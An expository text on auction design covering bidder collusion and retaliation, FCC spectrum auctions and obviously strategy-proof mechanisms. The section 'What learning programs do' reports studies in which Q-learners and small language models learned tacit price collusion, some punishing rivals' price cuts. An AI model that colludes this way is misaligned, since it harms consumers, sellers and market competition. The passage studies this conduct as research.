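A punishment that loses money in one sale can be profitable if the same bidders meet again. *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions* (Aoyagi, 2003) describes a pact that two bidders can keep up without paying each other. Before each auction, they tell a go-between what the item is worth to them. The go-between tells the bidder with the higher report to bid the reserve price, the lowest the seller accepts, and tells the other to stay out. This gives each bidder a reason to exaggerate, so to discourage it, a high report may be followed by a run of auctions whose rules favour the other bidder. If either bidder disobeys an instruction, the pact ends and both bid competitively from then on.

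A simpler pact gives an idea of the stakes. Suppose each sale is a sealed second-price auction with no reserve price, and each bidder's value is drawn afresh, uniformly between 0 and 1. The average profit per bidder and sale is

- 1/6 if both bid honestly,
- 1/4 if they take turns and the other stays out,
- 1/3 if the one with the higher value always gets the item for free.

Under turn-taking, a bidder may be tempted to win out of turn when he could get an item worth 1 to him for free. If the punishment is honest bidding in every later sale, he resists only if a dollar in the next sale is worth at least about 91 cents to him today. The punishment is credible because honest bidding is the dominant strategy in each single sale.

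Aoyagi's scheme does not reach 1/3, because the runs that favour one bidder sometimes give the item to the bidder who values it less. It also relies on communication before each sale. But Aoyagi reports that Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn prove that, even without such communication, bidders in repeated first-price auctions can do better than under the best fixed scheme. Aoyagi's bidders also don't need to see each other's bids, since his results still hold if the auctioneer announces only who won. This is one reason some auctioneers also conceal bidders' identities.

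A bidder's reputation can deter rivals even without an agreement between them. Bikhchandani's *Reputation in repeated second-price auctions* (1988) studies two bidders in a series of auctions for items that are worth the same to both, though neither knows exactly how much. Winning such an item suggests that the winner overestimated its value, especially if the other bidder is known to be aggressive. The rival of an aggressive bidder therefore bids less in later auctions, and the aggressive bidder pays less. This mechanism disappears with private values, because Alice's value doesn't depend on what Bob thinks of the item. Kwiek's *Reputation and Cooperation in the Repeated Second-Price Auctions* (2011) covers a broader class of second-price auctions. If only one of two patient bidders has a reputation, the other seldom challenges him, and he gets most of the surplus. If both have one, they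 fight each other for so long that the seller gets nearly all of it.

### Retaliation in the American spectrum auctions

The best-documented punishments occurred in the radio-licence auctions of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, examined the sale that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. It offered three licences, called the D, E and F blocks, in each of 493 local markets, for a total of 1,479. Bidding stayed open on all the licences until a round passed without a new bid on any of them. After every round, the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name. Companies bid in whole dollars, and their bids often ran into the millions, so they could use the last three digits to send messages at almost no cost.

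US West and McLeod both wanted the D-block licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. These are their bids from round 58 on for Rochester and for two of McLeod's licences in Iowa:

| Round | Rochester | McLeod's licences |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod bids $795,000 | |
| 59 | US West bids $875,000 | US West bids $313,378 for Waterloo, which McLeod held at $287,000 |
| 60 | | McLeod retakes Waterloo for $345,000 |
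| 62 | McLeod bids $963,000 | |
| 64 | US West bids $1,059,000 and wins | US West bids $62,378 for Marshalltown, which McLeod held at $56,000 |
| 65 | | McLeod retakes Marshalltown for $69,000 |

US West ended its bids in 378 to tell McLeod which licence to leave alone. It also bid on several of McLeod's other licences in the same rounds. McLeod had to raise its bids by $58,000 and $13,000 to get the two licences back, while US West paid nothing for the punishment. But US West risked having to buy Waterloo for $313,378 if McLeod didn't outbid it.

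Punishment also worked without codes. NorthCoast and NextWave were bidding against each other for Canton, Ohio. In round 161, NorthCoast suddenly bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held at $1,217,000 for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000, which was $256,000 more than its old bid, and NorthCoast won Canton two rounds later for $947,011. (NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, as a kind of signature.)

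Cramton and Schwartz had a computer search the 23,157 bids for this pattern and then checked the candidates by hand. They confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of them with codes. In 19 of the 37, the punisher took no more than five rounds to place the winning bid on the licence it wanted. I would not rely much on this success rate of about one half, because they had dropped some single attempts that failed and some that succeeded suspiciously fast.

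The effect on prices is less clear. Licences won after a successful punishment were hardly cheaper than a statistical model predicted. The estimated loss was $12 million to $18 million, in a sale that raised over $2 billion. But the six bidders, out of 153, that regularly punished others or sent signals won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the D and E blocks, after adjustment for market characteristics, they paid $3.06 per inhabitant, 31% less than the $4.41 the other bidders paid. (Cramton and Schwartz give 36%, which matches the difference divided by the midpoint of the two prices.) On the F block, where competition was stiffer, the adjusted prices were $1.23 for the six and $1.47 for the others.

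Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the possibility of punishment kept rivals away, so that the cheapest licences were those where nobody needed to punish. This explanation fits the numbers, but any other advantage these six companies had over the rest would fit them too. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial and make no claim about what the bidders intended.

The FCC later made bidders choose from a list of fixed increments, which ended coded digits, but bidders could still retaliate without them. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, reports that a researcher named Rose applied the same method to another set of just over 16,000 bids and found 31 cases of retaliation. The target withdrew at once in 13 of them.

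### The German sale of 1999

On 28 October 1999, Germany auctioned ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum to its four operators. The sale ended after three rounds, though observers had expected days of bidding. Mannesmann opened with 36.36 million marks for each of blocks 1 to 5, 40 million for each of blocks 6 to 9, and 56 million for the slightly larger block 10. The minimum was only 1 million marks per megahertz. T-Mobil replied with 40.01 million for each of the first five blocks. The two smaller operators gave up, and nobody bid in the third round.

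Several economists saw collusion in this. Grimm and colleagues, who had advised one of the bidders, disagree. On their account, Mannesmann's opening bids drove out the small operators and showed T-Mobil how to divide the blocks. After that, each of the two large operators did best by settling for half, as in the clock model, where bidders can reach the equal split at the lowest price without a pact. The sale can't show who is right, because no bidder punished another. T-Mobil may have feared retaliation, or it may have preferred five blocks at a low price to a fight over ten.

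Neither the American nor the German auction was truthful to begin with. Suppose two identical licences are for sale in an ascending auction of this kind. Alice values each at 60, and Bob wants only one, which he values at 50. If both are honest, the price rises to 50, and Alice gets both licences for a profit of 20. If she asks for only one, she gets it for almost nothing, for a profit of nearly 60. The auction therefore fails the equilibrium check even when Bob is honest and nobody makes a threat. So the American record shows that bidders do punish one another, sometimes at considerable risk, but not that threats defeat a truthful design.

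### What learning programs do

When the bidders are programs, researchers can test for punishment directly by copying a running market and making one participant deviate in the copy. Tran and Yu did this for programs that set prices or trade an asset. In the pricing game, for example, if both firms charge 1.81, the researchers force one down to 1.63 for one period and compare the other's next price with its price in the undisturbed market.

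Simple learning programs called Q-learners, which keep a table of how profitable each action has been, did punish price cuts in the pricing game. They responded to a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money. In the trading game, Q-learners got 86% of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome, but they did not react to cheating, and cheating was profitable.

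Tran and Yu also trained small language models against different opponents. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Some models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. When each model played against a copy of itself, both kinds earned almost the full monopoly profit, but only the second kind punished, and only in four of nine training runs. No model learned to wage the costly price war that would have deterred the cheater. Among models given only instructions, most that wrote about price wars never started one.

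The evidence from auctions is less direct. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), found that Q-learners in first-price auctions lowered their bids to an average of 0.24, while those in second-price auctions kept bidding high. Under a theory based on punishment, collusion would be roughly equal in both. They attribute the difference to learning. When both bids are low in a second-price auction, any higher bid increases short-run profit, whereas in a first-price auction only slightly higher bids do. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low bids to specific, symmetric Q-learning programs.

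*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning bidders kept their rewards above the competitive level, particularly when the network was congested, and met several criteria for tacit collusion. The paper presents this as a warning rather than a firm conclusion. High prices alone are weak evidence of punishment, because programs that learn side by side can make correlated errors that keep prices up without any threat, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes. That paper also cites an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, in which programs from separate training runs returned to competitive prices on average when they met. Behavior learned against one opponent may therefore not work against another.

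### Choosing a standard

A designer who has an ex post equilibrium can go back through the game tree and check what each punishment would cost the bidder who carries it out. If it costs him nothing, as in the payment round of a VCG auction, there is little reason to expect him to hold back, and the designer should insist on dominant strategies. If every punishment is expensive and the bidders are strangers who won't meet again, ex post equilibrium is a reasonable standard, especially when dominance would require far more communication. When a few companies know each other's business and meet in one auction after another, the cost of a punishment in a single sale doesn't reliably predict whether a bidder will carry it out.

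The designer also has to decide how many rounds the game tree includes, because a proof of dominance covers only those rounds. For example, a monthly sealed second-price auction is dominant-strategy truthful if each month counts as a separate auction, but not if the bidders treat the year as one game.

Even when a proof of truthfulness covers every round, bidders can still gain by paying each other outside the auction. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only bidders for an item worth 10 to her and 7 to him. In a sealed second-price auction, she makes a profit of 3 and he makes nothing. If she pays him 3 to stay away, she gets the item for free and makes 7 after the payment, while he makes 3. Honest bidding is still a dominant strategy within the auction, but both do better by agreeing beforehand that Bob will not take part.

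## Clock auctions that no threat can break

A designer who insists on dominant-strategy truthfulness can still have several public rounds if there is only one item to sell. In an ascending clock auction, the auctioneer announces a price that starts low and rises in steps of 1. At each price, every remaining bidder says whether she stays or leaves, and everyone hears the answers. A bidder who leaves cannot come back. As soon as only one bidder stays, she gets the item at the price on the clock. If the last bidders all leave at the same price, nobody gets it. An honest bidder stays as long as the price is no higher than her value.

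### The proof

Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice. At every price she might face while bidding honestly, the threat check compares her worst possible outcome from staying honest with her best possible outcome from deviating.

- At a price of 10 or less, she should stay. An honest Alice never buys at more than 10, so at worst she makes nothing. If she leaves, she makes exactly nothing.
- At a price of 11, she should leave, for a profit of 0. If she stays, she either buys at a loss or leaves later with nothing, so her best result is also 0.

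Honesty passes in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy.

The proof requires leaving to be worth exactly zero, and a poorly chosen rule for ties can violate this condition. Suppose that when the last two bidders leave together, the auctioneer draws lots and sells the item to one of them at the previous price. If the clock stands at 10 and Bob is about to leave, Alice makes 0 by staying but gets an even chance of buying the item for 9 if she leaves too.

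### What threats can do to a clock auction

Bob may announce that he will outbid Alice forever. If he means it, she makes nothing. But she would also make nothing by leaving at 3, and staying beyond 10 could only lose her money. Bob can therefore take away her profit without making any other plan more profitable than honesty.

In the serial second-price auction, Bob could make his bid depend on Alice's because he heard hers first. He could bid 9 if she bid 10, and 0 if she bid 11. In the clock auction, a bidder who plans to stop at 10 acts the same as one who plans to go on to 11 until the price passes 10. By the time Bob can tell which plan Alice is following, she can no longer make a profit.

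This protection disappears if bidders can name their own prices, as they do in many auction rooms. Bob can then plan to give up if Alice jumps straight to 6, but keep bidding up to 9 if she raises in small steps.

It also disappears if the auctioneer sells a second item afterwards. As in the two sealed sales, Bob can plan to drive up the price of the second item if Alice won the first, and to leave early if she did not. Leaving the first sale is then worth to Alice whatever Bob lets her have in the second, instead of zero. Running the two clocks at the same time does not help, since Bob can watch one clock and react on the other.

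### Obvious strategy-proofness

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned the comparison of worst and best into a definition. Take a bidder $i$ with valuation $v_i$, and let $x$ be any point where a deviation $s_i'$ first departs from honest play, described by what she knows at that moment. Honest play is **obviously dominant** if, at every such point,

$$\min_{s_{-i},\,c}\, u_i(v_i;\,S_i(v_i),\,s_{-i},\,c)\;\ge\;\max_{s_{-i},\,c}\, u_i(v_i;\,s_i',\,s_{-i},\,c),$$

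where $s_{-i}$ ranges over the rivals' plans and $c$ over the results of any lotteries in the auction, as long as play reaches $x$. An auction is **obviously strategy-proof** if honest play is obviously dominant for every bidder. The threat check is more lenient, because it holds fixed whatever the rivals say at the same moment as Alice. The clock auction passes the stricter test too, since its proof never used the rivals' messages.

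Ron proves that the two tests give the same result if the auction has no lottery, exactly one bidder speaks at each node, and everyone hears every message. The sealed second-price auction passes only the threat check, and it violates the one-speaker condition because its bidders all speak at once. If bidders speak in turn but Bob does not hear Alice's bid, the auction is still effectively sealed.

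A strategy can also pass one test and fail the other when the auction includes a lottery. Suppose Alice is the only bidder and names a price. The auctioneer then draws a price between 0 and 20 and sells her the item at that price if it is no higher than hers. Naming her value, 10, is dominant, but she may get nothing, while naming 11 may get her the item for 0.

The reason, as Li points out, is that ordinary dominance averages over chance, whereas obvious dominance treats chance like another player.

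Ron also notes that the designer can convert any obviously strategy-proof auction into one where bidders bid in turn and in public. Part of this conversion comes from a revelation principle in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016). So for auctions without lotteries, any limit on what obviously strategy-proof auctions can achieve also applies to every dominant-strategy truthful auction where bidders bid in turn and in public.

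Li's own motive was that people often fail to see that a strategy is dominant. Telling them may not be enough, because such claims are sometimes false. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that Google wrongly advertised its first advertising auctions as strategy-proof. Li imagines a bidder who knows which results can follow each of her plans but can't compare two plans case by case. For instance, she can't work out that if a bid of 11 would win at a price of 8, so would a bid of 10. Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones such a bidder can recognize as dominant.

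Li also proves that obviously strategy-proof auctions achieve exactly the outcomes an auctioneer can support when he can only make each bidder promises whose breach that bidder could detect. In a sealed second-price auction, Alice can't check that the second-highest bid is real. An auctioneer who reads her bid of 10 and invents a rival bid of 9 is doing what Bob did in the serial auction. He can invent a rival in a clock auction too, and Alice may pay more as a result, but honest bidding is still her best plan.

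Obvious strategy-proofness also ensures that no group of bidders can deviate in a way that makes every member strictly better off, because the first member to deviate cannot gain from it. It does not rule out bribes that bidders pay each other outside the auction.

### Do people bid better against a clock?

Li tested the idea in 2015 on 144 students at Ohio State University, in 36 groups of four. Half of the groups played ten rounds of a clock auction, and the other half ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction. The prize was worth a different amount to each student, between $10 and $130. Every group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by a random margin of up to $3, and paid that bid plus the margin. The instructions did not mention dominant strategies.

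If everyone is honest, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. The average gap between the two was as follows:

| | Sealed | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Variant, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Variant, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These are large errors, given that the winner of a standard auction would make only about $4 on average under honest bidding.

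The students also played a game without bids, in which four people receive four money prizes in order of priority. In one version they picked in turn, which is obviously strategy-proof, and in the other they all submitted ranked lists at once. With lists, 36% of the games ended in an outcome that honest play would not have produced, compared with 7% when they picked in turn.

Strictly speaking, honest bidding was not dominant in the auction part of this experiment, because the same four people met for ten rounds and saw each other's bids after every round, so they could have punished one another. Li acknowledges the problem and assumes that the students treated each round separately. In 2017 Li reran the prize game with 404 students who each played once, for prizes of up to $15, and the failure rates were 40% and 8%. Repetition therefore can't explain the difference in the prize game, but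 Li did not run a one-round version of the auctions.

*Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022), a replication using Li's materials and the same values, casts more doubt on the explanation than on the results. It used a richer comparison of formats to isolate the effect of bidding against a running clock, and found no significant effect. Almost all of the difference came from how the formats gave feedback, which should not matter in theory. Their short summary, *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, adds that bidders' learning depends largely on how the auctioneer presents the information. An auctioneer who has to use sealed bids may therefore get much of the benefit by improving the feedback.

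### Clocks with a different price for each bidder

The proof for one item used only the facts that the price never moves in the bidder's favour and that she can leave for a fixed payoff whenever it moves against her. The price can therefore differ between bidders. Li proves that if each bidder can only win or lose, every obviously strategy-proof auction is essentially a "personal-clock auction", in which each bidder faces her own price. How fast that price moves may depend on what the other bidders have done.

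*Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) studies a large family of these auctions, called deferred-acceptance clock auctions. Milgrom and Segal advised the FCC on using one to buy broadcasting rights from television stations, so it could sell the frequencies to mobile-phone companies. The stations that did not sell had to fit into the remaining channels without interfering with one another.

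Suppose only one channel remains for three stations in a row. Stations 1 and 3 can share it, but station 2, in the middle, would interfere with both. The government has to buy either station 2 or both of the others. The rights are worth 4, 12 and 5 to the owners of stations 1, 2 and 3. The auction runs like this:

1. The auctioneer gives each station a weight equal to the number of stations it interferes with, here 1, 2 and 1. He sets a base price of 20 and offers each owner the base price times the weight, so 20, 40 and 20.
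2. He lowers the base price gradually. Whenever an owner's offer falls, the owner can leave the auction and keep broadcasting.
3. When the base price drops below 6, the offer for station 2 drops below 12, and its owner leaves.
4. Stations 1 and 3 no longer fit on the channel. The auctioneer therefore stops lowering their offers and buys both stations for 6 each.

An honest owner stays as long as the offer covers what the rights are worth to him, so he never loses money. Leaving earlier earns him nothing, and staying longer can only lead to a sale at a loss. He doesn't need to understand or trust the auctioneer's formula if he knows his offer will never rise and he can leave whenever it falls.

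A VCG auction would buy the same two stations but pay $12-5=7$ for station 1 and $12-4=8$ for station 3, a total of 15 instead of 12. It is also open to collusion, because each owner would get 12 if both claimed that their rights were worth nothing.

But the clock auction does not always buy the right stations. Suppose the values are 7, 12 and 2. The owner of station 1 leaves first, when the base price drops below 7. Station 2 no longer fits, so its offer stays at 14, while the offer for station 3 keeps falling until its owner leaves as well. The government buys station 2, worth 12, when it could have bought stations 1 and 3, worth 9 together. Milgrom and Segal show that no choice of weights avoids such mistakes for all values.

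### The American incentive auction

The FCC's auction, which ended in 2017, paid stations about $10.1 billion and sold the frequencies for about $19.8 billion. Of 2,990 American and Canadian stations, all but 175 stayed on the air. The offer to a station was the base price times the square root of the product of its interference count and the population it reached. Before lowering an offer, the auctioneer's software had to find a way to fit the station in with those already staying on the air. It ran about 75,000 such checks, with more than a million constraints on which stations could use which channels. If the software ran out of time, it treated the station as not fitting, which left the owner's offer unchanged and did no harm to honest bidding.

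VCG payments could not be computed accurately enough for the full auction. Each is a difference between two maximum welfares, and with 2,000 stations an error of 1% in one of them would change the payment by 20 times the value of an average station. Milgrom and Segal therefore compared the clock auction with VCG in five simulations with 202 stations in and around New York, assuming honest bids and a separate owner for each station. The stations that the clock auction took off the air were worth 5% more on average than the best possible set, and 10% more in the worst case. The clock auction paid owners 24% less on average than VCG and took 1.5 hours of computer time, while VCG took more than 90 days.

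In reality, investors had bought several stations in some markets, and honest bidding was not a dominant strategy for them. Suppose only one of three stations can use the last channel, so the government has to buy the other two. It offers the same price for each station, starting at 20 and falling. One investor owns stations worth 4 and 8 to him, and the third station is worth 5 to its owner. If the investor is honest, he withdraws the station worth 8 when the price falls below 8 and sells the other for 8, a profit of 4. If he withdraws it at the first price cut, he sells the other for almost 20. This auction fails the equilibrium check without any threat, because withdrawing one station early raises the price he gets for the other. Milgrom and Segal can't say how much this happened, since the law keeps the bids secret.

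### Several items defeat the clock

Bidders who want different sets of items cause a deeper problem. Bade and Gonczarowski show that Li's positive result for one good does not extend to several, and Ron proves how much is lost. The argument is shortest for two identical units and two bidders, each of whom may be

- modest: any unit is worth 1, and a second adds nothing,
- keen: any unit is worth 5, and a second adds nothing, or
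- greedy: both units together are worth 16, and one alone is worth nothing.

Suppose an obviously strategy-proof auction always achieves more than half of the best possible welfare, never pays bidders, and never causes honest bidders to lose money. Let Alice be the first bidder whose honest message depends on her type, and suppose she is keen.

If she is honest, Bob may turn out to be greedy. He must then get both units, because 5 is less than half of 16, and she makes 0. If she pretends to be modest, Bob may be modest too. Each must then get a unit, and she pays at most 1 for hers, so she makes at least 4. If she pretends to be greedy and Bob is modest, she gets both units for at most 4, and makes at least 1. (The price can't exceed 4, because a bidder who valued the pair at only 4 would also have to win it, and dominance requires the same price for both.)

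Since the worst payoff from honesty is 0, Alice must send the same message whether she is keen, modest or greedy. Her message therefore doesn't depend on her type. The same holds for Bob, so the auctioneer can never find out which of them is greedy, and no such auction exists.

With a longer version of this argument, Ron shows that for $m$ items and $n$ bidders, no obviously strategy-proof auction without lotteries guarantees an approximation ratio better than the smaller of $m$ and $n$. This limit holds even for additive bidders and for bidders who want only one item, however much they communicate. An auctioneer can reach that ratio by selling all the items as one bundle on a single clock. With ten additive bidders and ten items, the bundle sale may achieve only a tenth of the best welfare, whereas ten simultaneous sealed second-price auctions achieve all of it. An auction with public messages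 and no lottery can do better only if bidders speak simultaneously at some point, at least if it has to work for every combination of values.

An auction can do better when its designer knows more about the bidders' values. Ron gives an obviously strategy-proof and efficient auction for additive bidders who value each item at zero, a low amount or a high amount, say 0, 3 or 10. In this example, every item costs 3. The bidders first take turns picking items they value at 10, then do the same with the remaining items they value at 3. An honest bidder makes 7 on each item she picks in the first round and nothing on those she picks in the second, so rivals cannot reward or punish her in the second round. Li also cites work showing that when items are substitutes and values are drawn independently at random, some obviously strategy-proof auction achieves, on average, at least half of the best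 possible welfare.

### What a bidder's first message must settle

Dominant-strategy truthfulness allows more kinds of auctions if bidders can speak simultaneously, but Dobzinski and colleagues prove that when valuations are general, the auction must still be what they call semi-simultaneous. Roughly, this means that the auction fixes a bidder's allocation and payment right after her first message, unless she sends one special message that postpones the decision.

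The exact theorem concerns the first node in the pruned tree where Alice's message depends on her valuation, with the other bidders' messages at that node held fixed. A set is decisive if, from there on, Alice has a plan that guarantees her that set, or a larger one containing it, at the lowest price the set has at any leaf she can still reach. After each of her possible messages, except at most one, every set she can still end up with must be decisive. After those messages, she may still have choices to make, but her rivals can no longer change the profit she gets by being honest.

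To see why there can be only one exception, suppose Alice can ask for the lamp or the desk, and Bob later decides whether the item she asks for costs her 3 or 6. Either item is worth 4 to her, and having both is worth no more. If she asks for the lamp, Bob can make it cost 6, although he would have let her have the desk for 3. If she asks for the desk, he can do the reverse, so neither request is dominant. General valuations include one like Alice's for any two sets that rivals could still make more expensive, so no dominant-strategy auction can leave such sets available after two different messages.

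A clock auction for a single bundle satisfies the theorem's condition, because staying is the only message after which a bidder's outcome still depends on her rivals. Running two clocks at once, one for the lamp and one for the desk, fails the condition because a bidder can stay on the lamp's clock alone or on the desk's clock alone, and either way the price she pays depends on what her rivals do next.

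## Restricting prices and allocations so that later rounds cannot hurt a truthful bidder

The two clocks for the lamp and the desk fail because Bob can still change Alice's price after hearing her choice. Every threat needs a later move that changes her price or takes away something she could have had. A designer can remove threats by fixing her price and the items available to her before anyone can react to her choice.

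Under the taxation principle, Alice faces a list of the sets she can get, with a price for each. Suppose this list is final when she first says anything that depends on her valuation, or becomes final through messages that others send at that same moment. From then on, her messages only select an entry from the list. If honest play always selects a most profitable entry, she cannot do better by deviating, whatever the others say later, and the auction passes the threat check.

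### Posted prices

The simplest way to fix the list is for the seller to write it himself. *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* (2015) defines such a sale for a service that he can provide to $k$ people. He offers a price to one buyer at a time, approaching each at most once, and stops once $k$ buyers have accepted. A buyer should accept if the price is no higher than her value. With several different items, the seller puts a price on each, and the buyers take turns choosing their favourite set from what is left. Earlier buyers may have taken something Alice wanted, even out of spite, but they did so before she chose, and later buyers can't affect her.

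The seller may use earlier answers to set prices for later buyers, but he must not approach the same buyer twice. Suppose he offers Alice an item for 7 that is worth 10 to her, and plans to offer it to her again for 3 if nobody buys it. Accepting the first offer earns her 3, but refusing it can earn her 7 if Bob, another buyer, also refuses, so answering truthfully is not a dominant strategy for her.

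The sale's welfare depends on the prices. In the earlier example, Alice valued the lamp at 6, the desk at 5 and both at 8, and Bob valued them at 7, 3 and 9, so the best welfare was 12. If the lamp costs 5 and the desk 3, Alice buys the desk and Bob the lamp, whoever goes first. If each item costs 1 and Alice goes first, she buys both, for a welfare of 8. If each costs 10, nobody buys anything.

For XOS valuations, fairly good prices always exist. The value of a set to an XOS bidder is a sum of separate amounts for its items, taken from whichever of her additive valuations gives the set the highest total. The seller takes the best allocation, splits each winner's value in this way, and prices every item at half its amount. By a lemma that Dobzinski (2016), in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, proves, and that others had proved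 in similar forms, the sale then achieves at least half of the best welfare, in whatever order the buyers come:

- Each item that sells brings in half its amount as revenue.
- The items that stay unsold were available all along. The bidder who gets them in the best allocation could have bought them for half of what they are worth to her, so her profit is at least the other half.
- Welfare is the sum of revenue and profits, so it is at least half of the total.

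In the example, the lamp would cost 3.5 and the desk 2.5. Alice would then make 2.5 on either item. If she goes first and takes the lamp, Bob buys the desk, and welfare is 9.

A seller would need to know the bidders' valuations to calculate these prices. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, in *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014), assume only that he knows the probability distribution from which each valuation is drawn. He sets the prices before the bidders learn their values, and if their valuations are XOS, he can achieve a constant fraction of the best welfare on average. This is consistent with Ron's limit on obviously strategy-proof auctions, which applies to guarantees for every combination of values.

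The seller gives up competition between the bidders. An item priced at 5 goes to the first person who values it at 6, even if the next person in line values it at 20.

### Learning prices from other bidders

A seller without this knowledge can learn prices from the bidders themselves, as long as no bidder influences the prices she will face. He can divide the bidders at random, question some, and use their answers to set prices for the rest. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira introduced this approach for submodular bidders in 2006, with an approximation ratio of order $\log^2 m$ for $m$ items. Dobzinski improved the ratio to $\log m\cdot\log\log m$ in 2007, and Krysta and Vöcking improved it to $\log m$ in 2012. The 2006 and 2007 auctions essentially end in one sale with the same price on every item. Each buyer acts once in that sale, so the argument for posted prices applies.

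Dobzinski reached a ratio of order $\sqrt{\log m}$ in 2016 by letting prices differ between items. The auction works roughly as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, the auctioneer sells all the items as one bundle in a sealed second-price auction and stops. This covers cases where a single bidder accounts for much of the welfare, since the other bidders' answers would reveal little about the right prices for her.
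2. Otherwise he divides the bidders at random into three groups. He questions the statistics group to find a sensible range of prices.
3. He runs about $\sqrt{\log m}$ trial sales with the trial group, from low prices to high, each with a single price for all items. After each sale, a lottery decides whether he stops there and lets the purchases stand. If an item sells and he goes on, he guesses a new price for it, at or somewhat above the trial price.
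4. If no trial sale counted, he sells the items to the final group at the guessed prices.

No bidder influences her own prices here, but the auction is still open to a threat because members of the trial group face each other in more than one sale. Suppose the trial prices are 1 and then 4 per item, and Bob chooses before Alice in both sales. He takes nothing in the first sale. In the second, he plans to take both items if Alice asked for both in the first, and nothing otherwise.

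| Alice's choice at a price of 1 | Her profit if the first sale counts | Her profit if the second sale counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp and desk (honest) | 6 | 0 |
| Lamp only | 5 | 2 |

If the second sale counts, Alice does better by lying in the first. Dobzinski describes such a threat and acknowledges that the proof establishes an ex post equilibrium, but that honesty may not be dominant. Hiding each bidder's answers from the bidders who go before him would solve the problem. The auctioneer could also solve it by asking Bob for his choices in all the trial sales at once, and then asking Alice for all of hers. This is possible because the trial prices depend only on the statistics group. Bob would then have to say what he wants at a price of 4 before Alice has said anything.

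Assadi and Singla (2019), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, reduced the ratio to order $(\log\log m)^3$ by refining a separate price for every item over several iterations. They define truthfulness by dominant strategies and ensure it by using new bidders in each iteration, so that no bidder's answers affect her own prices. But each iteration consists of several sales to the same bidders. If these sales are held publicly in sequence, Bob can still threaten to use a later sale to buy what Alice wants. The auctioneer again has to collect each bidder's choices for all the sales at once, or conceal them.

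Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, avoid the problem by letting each bidder take part in only one sale. Their auction finds each item's price by repeated halving. Suppose the candidate prices for the lamp are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the auctioneer has divided the bidders at random into groups A, B and C:

| Sale | Price of the lamp | Result | Remaining candidates |
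|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | somebody buys it | 4, 8 |
| Group B | 8 | nobody buys it | 4 |
| Group C | 4 | | |

The other items go through the same search in the same sales. A lottery picks which of the three sales counts, and purchases in the other two are only practice. Each sale needs a chance of counting because the search can settle on a wrong price. If only one bidder wants the lamp, for instance, the other groups' purchases provide no information about its value to her.

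This auction is universally dominant-strategy truthful even if every message is public. When Alice's turn comes, earlier groups have fixed her prices, and earlier members of her own group have fixed which items are left. After she has chosen, nobody can change what she gets. Dobzinski and colleagues write that among the recent papers on price learning, only Dobzinski's explicitly claims dominance rather than ex post equilibrium, though the others' auctions probably have it too. The argument above establishes dominance for the one-sale design.

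To find the range of candidate prices, Assadi and colleagues first hold a sealed second-price auction for the whole bundle among about half the bidders. With probability 1/2, its result stands. Otherwise, those bidders get nothing, and the highest bid serves as an estimate of the largest value. The ratio is of order $(\log\log m)^3$ for subadditive bidders and $(\log\log m)^2$ for XOS bidders. Two of the $\log\log m$ factors come from the number of groups, because the proof can use a bidder's contribution to welfare only if she is in a suitable group and a suitable sale counts. The third applies only to subadditive bidders, for whom even the best prices researchers know how to find lose about that much.

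These ratios describe what happens for very large $m$. With 1,000 items there are about 30 candidate prices, which form six groups, and the constants in the proof then give a guarantee of no more than 1/576 of the best welfare. The auction may do much better in practice, but a seller with ten bidders can guarantee a tenth of the best welfare by selling everything as one bundle.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the lotteries. Dobzinski warns that running a truthful auction several times to get a better result usually destroys its incentives. A bidder who knows her sale won't count loses nothing by lying, and she may want to lie to raise a competitor's prices. If the auctioneer waits until the end to reveal which sale counts, she has a reason to choose carefully.

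### Fixing in advance what each bidder can win

A designer who doesn't want lotteries can restrict the auction to a published range of allocations. Each bidder reports her value for every set that she could get in one of them. The designer then chooses the best allocation in the range and charges VCG payments calculated within it. If each bidder could get only a manageable number of sets, one round is enough, so nobody can react to another bidder's report. Dobzinski and colleagues observe that almost all known deterministic truthful auctions for several items work this way.

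For example, the auctioneer may either sell everything to one bidder or sell at most one item to each. Each bidder then reports $m+1$ numbers. For subadditive bidders, this achieves at least $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the best welfare. The proof starts with the best unrestricted allocation and separates the bidders who get at least $\sqrt m$ items from those who get fewer.

- If the bidders with large sets account for at least half of the welfare, there are at most $\sqrt m$ of them. One of them therefore values her set, and so the whole bundle, at no less than $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the total.
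- If the bidders with small sets account for at least half, each has an item worth at least $1/\sqrt m$ of her set, by subadditivity. Giving each of them that item achieves $1/(2\sqrt m)$ of the total.

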